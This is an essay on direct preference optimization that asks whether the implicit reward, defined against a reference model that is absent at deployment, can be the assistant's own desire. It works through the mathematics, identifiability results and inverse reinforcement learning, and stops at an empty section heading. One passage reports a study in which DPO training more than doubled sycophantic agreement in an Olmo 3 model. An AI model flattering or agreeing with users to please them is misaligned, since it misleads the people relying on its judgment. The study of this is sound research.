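# Can a reward defined against an absent model belong to the assistant? The reference model in direct preference optimization

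## How DPO defines a reward from two models

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains language models on comparisons between answers. A developer collects prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and adjusts the model until it favors the better answers more strongly than before. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of turning a raw language model into a chat assistant.

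The mathematics of DPO gives every possible answer a number, the implicit reward, by comparing two models. The tuned model is the one that DPO training produces. The reference model is frozen and is usually a copy of the tuned model as it stood before DPO. Users talk only to the tuned model, and the reference model normally plays no part once training ends. Half of the formula for the implicit reward therefore refers to a model that is normally absent when the assistant, meaning the deployed model, answers users. This is a problem for reading the reward as something the assistant wants, even though the reward tracks what training taught the model to favor.

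### Policies and preference pairs

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and the text so far. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole answer:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer and $y_t$ its token at position $t$. A language model viewed as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt is called a policy. The term comes from reinforcement learning, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses it for both RLHF and DPO.

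The training data consist of preference pairs. Each has a prompt, a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ ("w" and "l" for winning and losing). Getting from such pairs to a reward takes an assumption about where the choices come from, and the standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of someone preferring one answer to another depends on their scores as follows:

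$$\Pr(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma(\Delta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}}, \qquad \Delta = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

The function $\sigma$ is the logistic curve, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give even odds, a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance of being chosen, and a gap of 3 gives it about 95%. Because only the gap matters, adding a hundred points to every answer to a prompt leaves the predicted choices unchanged. The whole derivation of DPO depends on this property.

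Nobody observes these scores. The model also assumes that a single score lies behind all the choices, which is doubtful when labelers disagree. Liu and colleagues note that ordinary DPO treats all labelers as having the same preferences, so it can bias the trained model toward the majority's preferences.

### Reward maximization with a KL penalty

RLHF uses preference pairs in two stages. First the developer trains a separate reward model, typically a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, to predict which answer people chose. Then reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers score highly. The second stage has this objective:

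$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. The second is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the policy's answers, of the logarithm of the policy's probability divided by the reference model's. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. The number $\beta$ (beta) controls how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the reference model.

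Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A learned reward is reliable only for answers similar to those in its training data, so a policy that moves far from the reference model can get high scores that don't reflect better answers. Without the penalty, the policy may also end up producing only a few high-scoring answers. The derivation therefore first uses the reference model as a safeguard, and only later uses it to define a reward.

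### From the optimal policy to the DPO loss

The objective above has an exact solution. Take one prompt and any reward function $r$. Writing out the KL penalty puts everything under a single average, and dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximization into a minimization:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta} r(x,y)\right]$$

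Now define a normalizing term, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, and with it a new distribution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

With these definitions the quantity to minimize becomes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The policy does not appear in $Z(x)$, so only the divergence matters, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when its two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$ itself. It takes the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. (The proof lets the policy take any shape whatever. A real network with a finite training run can only approximate the optimum.)

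This solution is of little direct use, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every answer the model could possibly write. Rafailov and colleagues get round the obstacle by running the formula backwards. Instead of asking which policy is best for a given reward, they ask for which reward a given policy is best. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

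The awkward term is still present, but it depends on the prompt alone and so has the same value for both answers in a preference pair. The Bradley-Terry model looks only at the gap between two rewards. On subtraction, $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels, and the probability of a human choice now contains nothing except policies. It remains to put the network in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of the unknown optimum and to choose its weights so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible. This is the DPO loss:

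$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\hat{r}_w - \hat{r}_l)\big]$$

The average runs over all the preference pairs, and $\hat{r}_w$ and $\hat{r}_l$ are the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected answers. For any answer $y$, the implicit reward is:

$$\hat{r}_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The implicit reward measures how much training raised or lowered an answer's probability, not how likely the answer now is. Suppose the reference model gives answer A a probability of 0.02 and answer B a probability of 0.50, the tuned model gives them 0.04 and 0.40, and beta is 0.1. The implicit reward of A is $0.1 \log 2$, or about 0.07, and that of B is $0.1 \log 0.8$, or about −0.02. A has the higher implicit reward, although the tuned model is still ten times as likely to answer with B.

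When the reference model is a copy of the starting model, every answer has an implicit reward of zero at the first step, because both models give it the same probability. Each training update then raises the log-probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and the update is larger when the implicit reward ranks the pair wrongly. Because the reference model's own probabilities never change, it affects only the size of these updates, through that weighting. Rafailov and colleagues found that a method that makes chosen answers more likely and rejected ones less likely without this weighting produced summaries that broke down into a single repeated word.

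The loss depends only on the gap between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected answers, so it does not guarantee that chosen answers become more probable. In *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, Lambert describes a common pattern in which both answers lose probability and the rejected one loses more. The preferred answer then has a negative implicit reward, which is a reason for caution in reading the sign as liking or disliking.

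Beta sets the scale of the implicit reward. With beta at 0.1, the default of the 2023 paper, the implied preference for one answer over another reaches 95% only once training has shifted the odds between them by a factor of about six trillion. Spread over the few hundred tokens of two ordinary answers, that shift is a modest adjustment at each token. Later developers have chosen very different values of beta, partly because some divide the log-ratio by the length of the answer. The sizes of implicit rewards from different training runs therefore can't be compared without knowing how each run was set up.

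### Which models training uses and which one ships

A simple DPO run holds two models in memory. The tuned model changes at every update, while the reference model only computes probabilities. Lambert points out that this doubles the memory needed for the weights, and that a developer can halve peak memory by computing the reference model's log-probabilities for the whole dataset beforehand. In the experiments in *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026), for example, the initial policy scores all the training and held-out pairs once, before the first update. No separate reference model exists during training, only its stored log-probabilities, one for each answer in the data.

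Researchers choose the reference model partly for convenience. It is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the earlier stage in which a model learns to imitate good answers. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of Japanese models, describes this arrangement, with beta set to 0.5. Rafailov and colleagues had no SFT model for their dialogue experiment, so they made one by training an off-the-shelf language model on only the chosen answers. That reference model had never served a user, and they made it only so that they could compute the loss.

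The assistant that reaches users contains the tuned model's weights and normally none of the reference model's. It produces answers from the tuned model's token probabilities, without dividing them by the reference model's. During training, the published DPO code does output a reward for each answer, but it computes these rewards separately from the loss and detaches them from the gradient, so they serve only for monitoring. The training updates depend only on differences between rewards.

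In recent open models DPO is usually one of several training stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI that go through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The French company Mistral places DPO last for both its instruction-following and its reasoning models, according to *Ministral 3* (2026). It uses an online variant, in which the model in training writes two fresh answers to each prompt and a reward model ranks them. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) trained the smaller of two Swiss public models with online DPO alone. The larger one gave short, brittle answers when trained this way, so they first ran ordinary DPO on a fixed dataset, and the two stages together raised its average benchmark score from 55.3% to 61.2%. *Thomson* (2026) has two DPO stages before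 reinforcement learning, one for broad preferences and one for research tasks that the model carries out as an agent. In the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), a first attempt at DPO made the model less accurate, and the developers had to switch off two mechanisms specific to its architecture. Lambert reports that reinforcement learning slightly outperformed DPO in several comparisons, and attributes DPO's continued use to its simplicity. Researchers also use DPO to give assistants a character, as Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) did in *Open Character Training* with eleven personas ranging from loving to malevolent.

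In these pipelines, "the tuned model" in the DPO formula is not always the model that users meet. For the larger Apertus model, the two are the same because the released version is the DPO checkpoint. In Olmo 3, reinforcement learning changes the weights again after DPO. One can still divide the final model's probabilities by those of the DPO reference model, but the ratio then reflects both DPO and reinforcement learning, so the preference data alone no longer account for it.

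### Two statements about where the reward is

Rafailov and colleagues give two descriptions of where the implicit reward is. At the start of their derivation, they write that "the policy network represents both the language model and the (implicit) reward," which suggests that the network alone contains the reward. About a page later, when explaining the gradient, they say the reward is "implicitly defined by" the language model and the reference model, a description on which both models are needed.

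This creates no conflict for the purposes of the 2023 paper, because the reference model is fixed throughout training. Only the policy network varies, so each setting of its weights corresponds to one implicit reward, and an engineer can treat the reference model as a constant. The reference model is like a pencil mark on a door frame that records a child's height last year. As long as the mark stays put, measuring the child today is enough to know how much the child has grown. But growth is not a feature of the child's present body, so someone who sees only the child cannot work it out.

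The second statement is the exact one. In the published code, the function that computes rewards takes both models' log-probabilities as inputs, and the paper's main theorem is about rewards expressed through some policy "and a given reference model". The first statement is true only with the reference model held fixed, and deployment removes that model. With a different reference model, the same tuned weights would have had different rewards, since many rewards fit one policy.

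### Why the implicit reward might look like a desire

The subtitle of the 2023 paper is "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", and Lambert insists that this is literally true, that DPO at its core learns a reward model and not only a policy. By construction, the tuned model is also the best possible policy for its own implicit reward, given the KL penalty. It acts just as an agent would if it pursued this reward and were penalized for departing from the reference model's behavior. Explaining an agent's behavior by what it pursues is close to what people ordinarily do when they ascribe desires, and one philosophical account, the reward theory of desire, ties wanting directly to reward.

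Maiya and colleagues used DPO to change an assistant's behavior. They had a second model answer prompts in character, following a written list of first-person statements about traits such as being unafraid to tease. Its answers were the chosen ones, and the untrained assistant's were the rejected ones. They then told the assistant to adopt one of two traits, without saying which, and had another model judge from the reply which it had picked. Across 25,000 replies, the trained assistants showed much stronger leanings among traits than before, and three base models converged on similar rankings (the average correlation between them rose from 0.44 to 0.87). This looks a good deal like acquiring preferences. However, the training also included a round of SFT on the model's writing about itself, so the change can't be attributed to DPO alone.

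DPO can also instill tendencies that nobody chose. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the rate of sycophantic agreement in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model more than doubled after the DPO stage and stayed high through the reinforcement learning that followed. People might describe an assistant that agrees too readily as wanting to please.

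Both results concern what the tuned model does, so neither shows that the implicit reward itself is what the model wants. Other methods can produce similar dispositions. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) used distillation to make models cautious with money, training each model to match the token probabilities of a copy of itself that had a description of the desired character in its prompt. It used DPO only as a baseline. If a trained character amounts to a set of desires, the distilled models have desires too, even though they were trained without a DPO loss.

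### The argument against

The case against treating the implicit reward as a desire of the assistant can be put in four premises.

1. The implicit reward depends on the reference model.
2. The reference model is not part of the assistant.
3. What depends on something outside a system is not an intrinsic state of that system.
4. An assistant's desires would have to be intrinsic states of it.

Therefore the implicit reward is not a desire of the assistant.

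An intrinsic property is one that a thing has because of how it is in itself, whatever else exists. Mass is the standard example. Being taller than one's sister is extrinsic, because it also depends on her height. If the premises hold, the implicit reward is extrinsic too, because it depends on how one model differs from another. This leaves open whether the assistant has desires of some other sort, perhaps ones reflected in a quantity computed from the tuned model alone.

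The word "depends" must mean the same thing in premises 1 and 3. Every weight in the tuned model depends causally on things outside the model, such as the training data and the reference model's influence on each update, but nobody would conclude that the weights are not intrinsic to the model. Premise 3 is therefore plausible only if "depends" means that the outside thing helps to make the fact what it is. The implicit reward depends on the reference model in this stronger sense, because the reference model's probability is a term in the formula. Changing that term changes the reward even if every weight of the tuned model stays the same.

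Premise 2 seems safe for an ordinary deployment, whether "assistant" means the weights, a running copy of them or the character that users meet. But it depends on an engineering decision that a developer could make differently. Premise 4 is the one a philosopher is most likely to reject. Some philosophers hold that what a person wants depends in part on their surroundings or past. On that view, a state could depend in part on something outside the assistant and still be the assistant's own desire.

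## What the deployed model determines about its reward

The first premise of the argument against is that the implicit reward depends on the reference model. The reference model's presence in the formula doesn't establish this, because a formula can include things that make no real difference. A person's weight in kilograms includes a unit, for example, but how heavy the person is doesn't depend on that unit. We can test the premise by keeping the tuned model fixed and putting a different reference model into the formula. When we do, the reward's ranking of the answers can reverse.

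### A policy fixes only a sum

The KL penalty is an average of two logarithms, the tuned model's minus the reference model's. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, a sequel to the DPO paper, separate the two and rewrite the training objective. They work token by token; for whole answers their version reads:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\,r(x,y) + \beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\big] + \beta\, \mathcal{H}(\pi)$$

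Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the policy's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads its probability over different answers. The reward and the reference model now appear only as parts of one sum, so lowering an answer's reward and raising its reference term by the same amount changes neither the objective nor the best policy.

The formula for the optimal policy, rearranged, shows the same thing:

$$r(x,y) + \beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) = \beta \log \pi(y \mid x) + c(x)$$

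Everything on the right comes from the tuned model, apart from $c(x)$, a constant for each prompt. A person who has the tuned model and knows beta can therefore work out the sum on the left, up to that constant, but not how it divides into a reward and a reference term. Replacing reference model A with reference model B shifts the implicit reward by:

$$\hat{r}_B(x,y) - \hat{r}_A(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_A(y \mid x)}{\pi_B(y \mid x)}$$

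The tuned model does not appear in this difference at all.

To see how much the shift can matter, suppose a user shows the assistant a poem and asks for an opinion. Only three answers are possible, and beta is 1.

| Answer | Tuned model | Reference A | Reward against A | Reference B | Reward against B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.34 | 0.3 | 0.51 |
| Mixed verdict | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.3 | 0 |
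| Criticism | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.4 | −0.69 |

Criticism has the highest reward against reference A and praise the lowest. Against reference B, the order is reversed. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the rewards against A imply a 74% chance of preferring criticism to praise, and those against B imply a 23% chance. The assistant has the same weights in both cases and praises the poem half the time. Someone who took the implicit reward for a desire would still conclude from A that the assistant wants to be frank and from B that it wants to flatter. Both columns of rewards correctly describe change, since the tuned model flatters less than A does and more than B does.

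The two reference models in the table differ a great deal, but in practice the candidates are usually checkpoints of the same model. Switching references reverses the reward ranking of two answers only if the references disagree about the odds between them by enough to outweigh the original gap in reward. The algebra shows that nothing in the tuned model prevents this, but experiments are needed to find out how often it happens.

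The answer that a tuned model gives most often need not have the highest reward, as the earlier example with two answers showed. Against reference A, it has the lowest. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) analyzes when this happens. The optimal policy favors the better of two answers only if the gap in reward is larger than beta times the logarithm of the odds by which the reference model favors the worse one. In the table, reference A favors praise over criticism by seven to one. The logarithm of seven is 1.95 and the gap in reward is only 1.03, so praise remains the most likely answer. The condition is sound, but the paper also treats this result as a hidden flaw in DPO's derivation, which is debatable because the derivation works with gaps in reward and does not assume that the policy ranks answers as the labelers do.

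### Models that nobody trained

Every language model is the best possible policy for its own implicit reward, given the KL penalty. The previous section gave this as one reason for taking the tuned model's implicit reward seriously as a desire, but it applies equally to any other model's.

To see why, take any model $\pi$ and any reference model with full support, meaning that it gives every answer a probability above zero. Use the implicit reward of $\pi$ as the reward in the formula for the optimal policy:

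$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\,\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right) = \pi(y \mid x)$$

The reference model cancels and the probabilities already sum to one, so the optimal policy is the starting model. The condition on the reference model is easy to meet, because a language model's last layer normally gives every token at least a tiny probability.

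A network with random weights passes this test too. It produces gibberish, but it is the optimal policy for its own implicit reward when a good chat model is the reference. That reward is low for sensible sentences and high for strings of random tokens, to which the random network gives far higher probabilities than the chat model does. In the 2024 paper, Rafailov and colleagues treat a model's token scores as a value function and similarly conclude that every language model is optimal for some reward, though the reward may not be smooth or well behaved.

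The other trivial case is a model compared with itself. The implicit reward is then zero for all answers by definition, as *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) notes. This is the situation at the first step of DPO training, and it holds for a carefully trained assistant as much as for a random network. If the implicit reward were the assistant's desire regardless of the reference model, using the assistant as its own reference would show that it is indifferent between all answers.

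It is no more informative that a model's own answers tend to score well. The average implicit reward of the answers a model produces is beta times its KL divergence from the reference model, which can't be negative. In the example the average is 0.09 against A and 0.12 against B, even though the two rewards rank the answers in opposite orders. For answers that the reference model produces, the average is zero or below:

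$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$$

Rafailov and colleagues use this identity in the 2024 paper to explain why, as Lambert describes, chosen answers end up with negative implicit rewards. Developers often make the reference model by supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers. The chosen answers then resemble the reference model's output, so their average reward has to fall as the tuned model moves away from the reference model. The researchers found the expected pattern when they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts. When they fine-tuned before DPO, the implicit rewards of chosen and rejected summaries both fell, while the gap between them grew. When they skipped the fine-tuning, the rewards of the chosen summaries stayed above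 zero. The sign of the chosen summaries' reward thus depended on how the researchers had prepared the reference model.

Beyond these trivialities, DPO fits the implicit reward to the labelers' choices. A well-trained model's implicit reward predicts many of those choices, whereas a random network's would do no better than chance. But this fit also depends on the reference model. If reference B replaced A, the same tuned weights would give an implicit reward that predicts labelers mostly prefer praise.

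### What Theorem 1 of the DPO paper proves

The claim that a language model is "secretly" a reward model rests on a theorem, and its wording matters here. Rafailov and colleagues begin by grouping rewards into equivalence classes. Two rewards belong to the same class if they differ only by a function of the prompt:

$$r(x,y) - r'(x,y) = f(x)$$

Such rewards predict the same human choices and have the same optimal policy under the KL penalty, so they are equivalent for DPO.

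Theorem 1 of the paper shows that if $\beta > 0$ and the reference model has full support, every class contains a reward of the form $\beta \log (\pi / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ for some policy $\pi$. The proof reuses a step from the DPO derivation, in which subtracting $\beta \log Z(x)$ from any reward in the class leaves a reward of this form. A further proposition shows that each class contains exactly one such reward, the one for which $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ sums to 1 over all answers. Policies and classes of rewards therefore correspond one to one, so training a policy directly loses no generality compared with training a separate reward model.

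But the theorem takes the reference model as given, and each reference model gives a different pairing. Up to constants, any two of the reward, the reference model and the policy determine the third. Theorem 1 fixes the reference model, lets the policy vary, and reaches every class of rewards. One can equally well fix the policy and let the reference model vary. Pick any reward $r$ whatever (bounded, so that the sum below is finite) and define a reference model by:

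$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)\, e^{-r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi(y' \mid x)\, e^{-r(x,y')/\beta}}$$

The implicit reward of $\pi$ against this reference is $r$, up to a constant per prompt. So the theorem that makes a language model a reward model depends on being given a reference, because without one the same language model is compatible with every bounded reward.

Both results are idealized because they allow any policy. As *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* points out, a network with a limited number of parameters can represent only some of the possible implicit rewards. The mirror image has a similar limit, because it might require a reference model that no real network computes. The reversal in the example, however, needs only ordinary distributions over three answers as its two reference models.

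So far, changing the reference model has changed the reward while the weights stayed the same. Suppose instead that a developer keeps the same labelers and trains again from the start with a different reference. Let the labelers' hidden scores for praise, a mixed verdict and criticism be −0.34, 0.41 and 0.69. With reference A, ideal training produces the tuned model in the table. With reference B, it produces a model that gives the three answers probabilities of about 0.15, 0.31 and 0.55. The implicit reward, measured each time against the reference used in training, is the same up to a constant, but the first assistant mostly praises poems and the second mostly criticizes them.

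Under ideal conditions, where labelers follow the Bradley-Terry model and the developer has unlimited data, the labelers' choices determine the implicit reward up to a constant per prompt, without any reference model. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that noisy choices of this kind reveal how much rewards differ, whereas choices without mistakes would reveal little more than the order of the rewards. The implicit reward's dependence on the labelers' choices suggests that it is better evidence of what they preferred than of what the assistant wants.

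### The comparison with units of measurement

A defender of the implicit reward can reply that all measurement needs a standard. Until 2019, a metal cylinder in a vault near Paris defined the kilogram. Stating an apple's mass in kilograms implicitly compared it with that cylinder, but mass is still intrinsic, and destroying the cylinder would not have changed the mass of any apple. Perhaps the reference model is likewise needed only to put a number on the reward, and is not part of the reward itself.

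The comparison fits some of the conventions in the formula. Beta works like a unit. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that multiplying a reward by some number has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing beta by that number. The constant for each prompt works like a choice of zero, as in converting Celsius to kelvins. Neither convention affects which of two answers to a prompt has the higher reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call such ambiguity unproblematic because rescaling a reward leaves the preference ordering unchanged.

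Even these harmless conventions limit what the implicit reward could show about desires. Its zero can differ from prompt to prompt, so it can only be used to compare answers to the same prompt. It does not support the claim that the assistant wants to give one answer about poetry more than it wants to give another about tax.

Unlike replacing the cylinder that defined the kilogram, changing the reference model can reverse which of two answers has the higher reward, because it adds a different amount to each. Height above the ground is a closer comparison. A tower in a valley can be taller than a cottage on a mountain even though its roof is at a lower elevation. Someone who knows only the elevation of each roof can't say which building is taller, because that also depends on the ground beneath each one. Likewise, the deployed model alone doesn't determine which answer has the higher reward,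 because that also depends on the value the reference model gives each answer.

The reference model cancels when two tuned models are measured against the same one, since their implicit rewards then differ by $\beta \log (\pi_1/\pi_2)$. But this quantity compares two assistants and doesn't measure either one on its own. A defender could also choose a reference that gives all answers the same probability, which turns the reward into the tuned model's own log-probability plus a constant, but this replaces the implicit reward with a reference-free measure. Or a defender could insist that the reference model used in training is the only correct one. That claim may be defensible, but it relies on the model's history, and the units comparison doesn't support it, because the way an apple grew doesn't make any one cylinder the correct standard for it.

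### Training as Bayesian updating

There is another way to read the formula for the optimal policy, on which the missing information is easier to see. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that it has the form of Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the strength of the evidence and rescales:

$$\underbrace{\pi^*(y \mid x)}_{\text{posterior}} \;\propto\; \underbrace{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}_{\text{prior}}\; \underbrace{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}_{\text{evidence}}$$

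The reference model is the prior, the reward supplies the evidence, and the tuned model is the posterior. Training brings the network as close to that posterior as it can. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof in a few lines for agents that act over many steps, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes the reward as specifying a log-likelihood. Beta controls how much the evidence counts, and a strong penalty keeps the update modest.

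On this reading, the implicit reward is beta times the logarithm of posterior over prior. It measures how strongly the evidence supported or counted against each answer, which the posterior alone does not determine. Suppose a doctor now thinks there is a 50% chance that a patient has a certain disease. If the doctor's estimate before the test was 10%, the result multiplied the odds of disease by nine, but if the estimate was 90%, the result divided them by nine. Reference models A and B in the table play the same role as the two earlier estimates.

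The doctor may remember the earlier estimate and so have both pieces of information. A tuned model, however, is normally deployed without the reference model that serves as its prior. Whether it could include the reference model, or someone could reconstruct it, depends on the particular system.

Korbak and colleagues argue that reward maximization is not what makes KL-penalized training work. Without the KL penalty, reinforcement learning collapses onto the highest-scoring texts, while generative distributional control, which minimizes a slightly different divergence and is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, gets comparable results. In their view, calling the penalized version reinforcement learning only redescribes it, using a made-up reward that includes the policy's own log-probability. If they are right, we don't have to see the tuned model as an agent pursuing a reward. We can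 describe the same probabilities just as fully as the result of updating a text generator on evidence, with no reference to goals or desires.

Proponents of the Bayesian reading call it preliminary and admit that it doesn't explain some regularities of actual training runs, such as reward rising roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence from the starting model. *Conditioning Predictive Models* adds that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training early. Real tuned models are therefore only approximately posteriors. This makes the reward harder to recover from the tuned model, since a posterior with unknown errors reveals even less about the evidence than an exact one.

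### Inverse reinforcement learning

Researchers faced the same difficulty long before DPO in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's reward from its behavior. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal and shows that they always include degenerate ones. The simplest is a reward that is the same for every action. All behavior is optimal under it, so no behavior can rule it out. The corresponding reward in DPO is the zero reward that a model gets when it is measured against itself.

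Agents that choose at random, with better actions more likely, reveal more. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents that maximize reward plus a bonus for entropy, and show that a policy $\pi$ is optimal for exactly the rewards of this form:

$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} \mathcal{T}(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

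Here $s$ is the agent's situation, $a$ is its action, and $\lambda$ is the weight on entropy, which corresponds to beta. The last term averages over the situations $s'$ that may come next, discounted by $\gamma$. The function $v$ gives the value of each situation and can be chosen freely. Every choice yields a different reward but the same behavior, because the policy alone does not separate what the agent gains now from what it expects later.

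When a language model's whole answer counts as one action, nothing comes next, so the last term vanishes and only one free constant per prompt remains. This constant is harmless because it only sets the reward's zero point. If each token counts as an action, there is a free number for every partial answer. A token's reward can then go up if the rewards of later tokens go down to match, while the total for a finished answer still changes only by a constant per prompt. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends results of this kind to continuous settings, where the reward is still determined only up to such reshuffling and is undetermined for situations that never arise under the policy.

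Cao and colleagues assume that the observer already knows what the agent is trading off against reward. A bonus for entropy is equivalent to a KL penalty with a reference that gives every action the same probability, so their theorem assumes a particular reference model. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the setting to other penalties and finds that the same observed behavior leads to a different reward when the penalty changes. Replacing the reference model is one such change. Uncertainty about the reference therefore adds to the ambiguity in the theorem, and this added uncertainty is the part that can reverse the order of answers.

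Extra observations can remove some of the ambiguity. Cao and colleagues prove that an observer can recover the reward up to a constant from two agents that share it but have different discount rates or act in sufficiently different environments. Similarly, suppose a developer using KL-penalized training trains two policies to the optimum with the same reward and reference model, one with beta at 0.1 and the other at 0.2. Dividing the first policy's probabilities by the second's cancels the reference model, and the logarithm of the ratio is five times the reward, plus a constant for each prompt. An observer with both models could therefore recover the reward without seeing the reference, but an assistant's users have only one model.

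Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is used for. Skalse and colleagues consider ambiguity harmless for a given purpose if every reward that fits the data gives the same result for that purpose. The ambiguity is harmless for predicting the deployed assistant's answers, because the reward against A combined with A gives the same probabilities as the reward against B combined with B. It matters for predicting the effects of more training. If a developer halved beta and trained again, praise would fall from 50% to about 30% under the first combination and rise to about 68% under the second. The ambiguity also matters for saying which answer the assistant most wants to give, as the table showed.

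Some recent work applies inverse reinforcement learning directly to language models. *IR³* (2026) reconstructs the reward behind RLHF by training a separate network to pick out the tuned model's answer from among several answers of a baseline model. The resulting reward network is standalone, but it still depends on the baseline through its training data, because it learns what distinguishes the tuned model from the baseline. The paper also acknowledges that several rewards can lead to the same policy. *Learning from Failures* (2025) notes that methods for inferring rewards from RLHF-trained models inherit the ambiguity of older inverse reinforcement learning methods, and tries to reduce it by giving special weight to cases that the inferred reward gets wrong.

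Armstrong and Mindermann give the most general result. They drop the assumption that the agent is rational and treat behavior as the product of a reward and a planner, meaning whatever process turns rewards into actions, biases included. Any reward then fits any behavior, given a suitable planner. An agent might care about nothing and have a planner that produces its behavior regardless. It might greedily pursue a reward for doing exactly what it does. Or it might have the opposite reward and be perfectly bad at getting it. Choosing the simplest explanation does not solve the problem, they argue, because these degenerate explanations are among the simplest, and reversing the signs of both reward and planner makes an explanation hardly any more complex. Observing the agent in more environments may not help either.

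In DPO the reference model is part of the planner, and much the same cases arise again. If the tuned model is its own reference, the reward is zero and the "planner" copies the reference. If the reference is uniform, the model is rewarded for doing what it does. The sign reversal also has a counterpart in the poem example, where a reference that gives the three answers probabilities of about 0.30, 0.37 and 0.33 yields the rewards against A with their signs reversed, plus a constant. If simplicity decided between these explanations, the zero-reward one would be a strong candidate because it needs nothing beyond the tuned model, and choosing it would mean concluding that assistants want nothing.

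This result was originally about people, which is a reason not to conclude too much from it. Human behavior doesn't determine human desires, yet few would infer that humans have none. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that people read one another's desires with the help of shared "normative assumptions" about what is roughly rational, which observation alone does not supply. Facts about the inside of a person's head may help too. The same may be true of a language model, because its weights contain more than its policy. Two networks can give every answer the same probability but compute it in different ways. The theorems show that an assistant's answer probabilities don't determine its implicit reward, but something else in the weights could still determine what, if anything, it wants.

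## Experiments that change or remove the reference model

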